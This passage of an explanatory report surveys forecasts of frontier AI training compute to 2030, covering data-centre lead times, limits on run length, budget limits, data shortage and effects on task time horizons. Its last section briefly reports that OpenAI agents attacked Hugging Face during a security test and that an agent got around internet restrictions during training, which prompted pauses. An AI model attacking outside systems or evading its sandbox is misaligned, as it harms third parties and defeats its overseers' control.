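Such a shortage might not make training runs smaller, since developers can put extra training compute into a small model that is cheap to run, as DeepSeek did with V4-Flash. But a run of 1e29 FLOP would occupy millions of chips for months before bringing in any revenue, while customers would pay to use those chips immediately.

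## Forecasts that expect growth to slow before 2030

Several forecasters think training runs will grow more slowly before 2030, because larger projects take longer to build, very long runs stop being worthwhile, or money runs short. The most detailed of these forecasts still reaches 2e29 FLOP in 2031, only a year later than the 2024 projection. In 2026 developers also began to pause some training for safety reasons, a possibility the 2024 projection left out.

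### Longer lead times

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would probably slow soon, because larger projects have longer lead times. Nobody knows how much revenue a model trained with a thousand times more compute would generate, and the cluster would cost at least a thousand times as much. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Investors are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase and see how much revenue the new models generate before deciding on the next. If each cluster takes longer to build than the last, the time between these decisions will grow.

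| Main task | One developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

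A developer can rent a thousand chips within days, enough for a run of about 1e24 FLOP. Upgrading a chip factory takes two years because the machines alone take 12 to 18 months to arrive. From the first row to the last, investment goes through about four tenfold increases and the lead time grows by four to five years, which gives Epoch AI's rule that each tenfold increase adds about a year.

Epoch AI applied the rule to OpenAI, which it thought had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. If that stock kept growing 2.2x a year,

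$15 billion × 2.2^5.3 ≈ $1 trillion

and OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, it would have one around 2035. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold steps, so adding one year for each would cause a delay of only about two years. Epoch AI gets five because the delays accumulate. The size of the effect is uncertain, and Epoch AI is not consistent about it. Its best guess is a year per tenfold increase, but it also says that the increase might be "4 months instead of 8 months".

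The rule applies to a developer's total compute. Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another one or two years if developers gave them a larger share of it. OpenAI apparently did not do this with GPT-6 Astra, which used only an estimated 7% to 15% of the company's compute. Making models 100 times larger every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold a year, which Josh You told Transformer was unrealistic. Doing so every three years would require about fivefold growth a year, which Transformer describes as ambitious.

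Spending has not slowed so far. OpenAI's compute bill grew 2.4x in 2025, and its plan for 2026 implies growth of about 3x. Developers have also built at least as fast as the table suggests. The table implies a lead time of two to three years for a site with 1 GW of facility power, which costs roughly $30 billion including chips. New Carlisle took 25 months from land clearing, Abilene took 29, and Colossus 2 took about 15. Epoch AI had acknowledged that the first Colossus, built in 122 days, was evidence against its argument, and Colossus 2 is further evidence at a larger scale. Epoch AI's example of a slow project was Meta's Hyperion, which was due in late 2029 or 2030 but is now on course to reach about 2 GW in January 2028.

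Investors did not have to wait for whole sites to open. The first chips at the three gigawatt sites were running 8 to 16 months after land clearing, and lenders released money for Anthropic's chips in stages as the chips arrived. This fits the idea that investors proceed step by step, but the steps overlap, which shortens the delay.

The argument is more convincing for chip factories. A new factory that a company decided to build at the end of 2026 would open in about 2031, so the chips of 2030 will have to come from factories that companies have already planned or from upgrades to existing ones.

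### How long a run is worth continuing

Epoch AI found that training time for leading language models had grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, based on 38 models. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But the longer a run lasts, the more outdated its chips and methods become. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses this tradeoff to calculate a maximum length for a run.

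Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model by a certain date. If it starts a month later, it loses a month of training, but it can buy better chips and use better methods. Epoch AI estimates that chips improve 1.35x a year at the same price and methods improve 3x a year. Together, these make each day of training worth about 12% more after a month's wait. A month is only 8% of a 12-month run, so the developer should wait, but it is 25% of a 4-month run, in which case the developer should start at once.

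The exact limit comes from maximising

(T − S) × e^(gS)

where S is the start date, T is the deadline, and g is the rate at which chips and methods improve. The maximum is at T − S = 1/g. If only chips improve, the limit is 42.6 months, according to *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a post that disputes the model. Adding better methods shortens it considerably:

1 ÷ (ln 1.35 + ln 3) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

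Sevilla and colleagues used the estimates available in 2022 to calculate a limit of 14 to 15 months on the length of a training run. *The longest training run* gives a limit of only 2.5 months if the developer's budget is also growing, since that is another reason to wait before starting. Epoch AI now leaves budgets out of the calculation because it thinks developers can add newly bought chips to a run that has already started.

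If the length of training runs keeps growing 1.4x a year, it would reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3x a year instead of 4.2x. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several clusters.

The limit on run length has little effect on the 2024 projection, which assumed runs of only about seven months. It matters more for forecasts that extend the past growth of 4x to 5x a year. Run lengths may already be well below the trend. The trend implies that the longest runs lasted about seven months when OpenAI released Astra, but leading runs reportedly took only around two months in 2025. If runs are still that short, developers can lengthen them about fourfold before reaching the limit, which would give growth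 one more temporary boost.

The limit on run length also depends on how fast chips and methods improve. If methods improved only 2x a year, the limit would rise to about 12 months. Slower progress in either makes longer runs worthwhile, which offsets part of the slowdown.

### When spending stops growing

In *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post on the online forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov argued that the growth of training runs depends on rising budgets, and that companies cannot keep raising them for much longer.

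He compared the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the one planned for Abilene in 2026. The Abilene cluster is about 160 times as fast, or 3.55x growth a year. Only about 1.4x a year comes from cheaper computing, and most of the rest comes from larger budgets. He estimated that the cost of the largest training system was rising 2.35x a year. At that rate, the cost would reach $140 billion in 2028, which he considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought probably impossible unless AI had become far more capable by then.

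If budgets stopped growing after 2028, compute would grow only 1.4x a year. Nesov calculated that the $140 billion system could do a run of about 5e28 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. Two years later the largest run would be

5e28 × 1.4² ≈ 1e29 FLOP

and it would reach 2e29 in about 2032. Eight-bit arithmetic could bring that forward by up to two years. The longer-term consequences are more severe. By his estimate, training systems will have become 2,000 times as fast between 2022 and 2028, and another 2,000-fold increase at the slower rate would take about 22 years.

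One commenter made the same calculation from the supply of chips. He expected production to grow about 1.3x a year and speed per unit of chip area about 1.2x, for a combined 1.56x. Nesov reached nearly the same figure by allowing investment to grow 1.1x a year. Commenters also expected Nvidia's profit margins to shrink, which would make chips cheaper. Nesov replied that this could cut the cost by at most about 60% and would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Another commenter thought the slowdown could be worse, because chip companies need growing research budgets to keep improving their chips.

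Nesov's forecast depends mainly on how much AI companies earn. A $770 billion training system would cost slightly more than the $730 billion that analysts expect the whole industry to invest in AI in 2026, so his doubts about 2030 are reasonable. But he assumed that AI would not be a transformative commercial success, and suggested that a product "mildly useful for everyone" might earn around $100 billion a year. Anthropic alone had annualised revenue of more than $47 billion by May 2026, so the assumption looks less secure than when he wrote.

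### Nesov's forecast for each year

Nesov (2026), in *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates each year separately instead of extending a trend. He estimates how much power a leading company will have and allocates between a sixth and a third of it to pre-training one model. He assumes each run lasts three months and uses 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation.

| Year of the model | Company's power at the end of the previous year | Power for pre-training | Pre-training compute |
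|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1–2 GW | 0.3 GW | 1.3e27 FLOP |
| 2027 | 3–4 GW | 1 GW | 6e27 FLOP |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 3 GW | 2e28 FLOP |
| 2029 | 17 GW | 5 GW | 8e28 FLOP |
| 2030 | 28 GW | 7 GW | 1e29 FLOP |
| 2031 | 40 GW | 11 GW | 2.2e29 FLOP |

In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a collection of his notes, Nesov forecasts that pre-training compute will grow about 4x a year until 2029 and only about 1.7x a year after that. He expects the large increase in 2029 to come partly from Nvidia's Rubin chips, which developers would use for their largest pre-training runs for the first time that year. He estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin systems does nearly three times as much 8-bit arithmetic as a gigawatt of the previous generation.

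Nvidia planned Rubin for 2026, but new chips take a long time to arrive in large numbers. Nesov estimates that cloud customers get access six to nine months after the first deliveries, and that a company needs another 12 to 18 months to install enough chips to serve many users. Until then, the company needs much of the new hardware for its customers.

These figures exclude reinforcement learning. If it used as much compute as pre-training, the total would reach 2e29 FLOP in 2030, matching the 2024 projection even with slower growth.

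The company's total power is less certain. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, 40 GW would cost about $1.5 trillion, while OpenAI reportedly planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. These figures are not strictly comparable, because a developer that rents its chips spreads the cost over several years. Nesov also gives one run a larger share of the company's compute than Astra probably received. If the 2031 model got 4 GW, a tenth of the total, instead of 11 GW, its pre-training compute would be about 8e28 FLOP.

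His starting point is a guess too. He thinks Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 probably took 1.3e27 FLOP, but Anthropic has not published a figure.

### Running short of text

Nesov expects a data shortage to make large runs less useful, even where it does not make them smaller, because developers increasingly use mixture-of-experts models. These models save compute but learn best from more text. He puts the best ratio at about 40 tokens per parameter for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, and at 240 tokens per active parameter for a model in which one in 30 parameters is active.

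For his 2028 model, with N active parameters, this gives

2e28 = 6 × N × 240N, so N ≈ 3.7 trillion

and about 900 trillion training tokens. Nesov assumes that developers have at most 200 trillion different tokens, perhaps half of them text. To make up for the 4.5-fold shortage, he has the developer train on the same data about twice and use about twice as many active parameters. By 2031 the shortage is 15-fold, and the model goes through the same data about four times.

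Repeating training data may work well enough as a substitute for new data. *Slowdown After 2028* cites a 2023 experiment in which repeating data up to about five times was hardly worse than using five times as much new data. But a commenter pointed out that the experiment used less than a trillion tokens. Larger datasets may already cover the same material many times in different words, in which case repeating them would teach the model less.

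Even the lowest estimate in the 2024 projection, which counts images and video, is 400 trillion tokens, twice Nesov's figure. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much useful training data exists beyond text.

Because of the data shortage and slower compute growth, Nesov guesses that models will improve less between 2028 and 2031 than between 2026 and 2028. But he has become more optimistic about reinforcement learning. In 2025 he thought it might mostly bring out abilities a model already had, but he now calls it the only way language models learn deep skills.

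### Ord's expectation for 2027

In February 2026, Toby Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He meant slower progress in what models can do, so his forecast does not rule out a training run of 2e29 FLOP.

Ord thought developers could increase RL compute about tenfold before it matched pre-training compute, and then tenfold again, since GPT-4.5 had shown that OpenAI could afford a run about ten times as large. New data centres and better methods would also help for a while. After that, further increases would be more expensive.

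He considers the returns to scaling poor in general. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. By that rule, a 400-fold increase from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP to 2e29 would reduce the error by only about a quarter.

A small drop in error can still be very valuable. One participant in the thread cited OpenAI's argument that better models bring in more revenue, which pays for the next increase in compute. Anthropic's rapid revenue growth supports this, though that growth could also come from cheaper inference or better products. Ord also expected scores on some tests to keep rising as developers spent more on inference, so an early slowdown could be hard to see.

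### What slower growth would do to progress

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) converted OpenAI's own spending forecasts into FLOP and found that the company's R&D compute would grow at about the past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that.

They estimated the effect on a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's R&D compute also grew at a steady rate. In their model, better methods come from experiments, and experiments require compute, so

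future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. Under OpenAI's projection, models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. The delay for an 80% success rate is seven years, because more of the remaining progress would come after compute growth had slowed.

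Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose developers used the same methods for models of different sizes. Time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, though the gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider two families decisive evidence.

The long delays depend on the assumption that compute, rather than researchers' time, limits the development of better methods. If AI systems could do much of the research, progress might continue with little extra compute. In its own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expects a milder slowdown, with more work on methods partly making up for limited compute.

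### Pauses in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had then paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier RL tasks for several weeks.

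OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent got around internet restrictions during training. According to the Associated Press, the company said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

At 4x growth a year, two weeks adds only about 5% to the size of the largest run. If a developer lost six months and then continued at the old rate, its largest run on any later date would be half as large as it would have been without the delay. But chips keep arriving and construction continues during a pause, so the developer can make up the lost growth by starting a larger run afterwards. A pause in training would reduce the largest feasible run in 2030 only if it also led companies to build less, for example because they earned less or investors lost confidence.

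An agreement to slow down for several years would have a much larger effect. In September, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress and for governments to cooperate. Altman agreed, according to the news agency ANI, but Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. In an Oxford lecture quoted by Nesov, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that slowing down would probably be good if it were possible, but that companies and countries were locked in competition.

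Suppose the largest run of late 2026 took 1e27 FLOP and developers agreed to double that size each year instead of quadrupling it. By late 2030 the largest run would be

1e27 × 2⁴ = 1.6e28 FLOP

instead of 2.6e29. This is only an illustration, since no forecaster appears to have estimated how much the pauses or a coordinated slowdown would reduce the training runs of 2030.

Two related estimates address only how less compute would affect progress. Whitfill and colleagues offer a web tool that converts any path of compute growth into time horizons, so users can enter a deliberate slowdown. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, the rate at which methods improve would take two or three years to fall by half, partly because companies would learn to make better use of their existing chips and staff.
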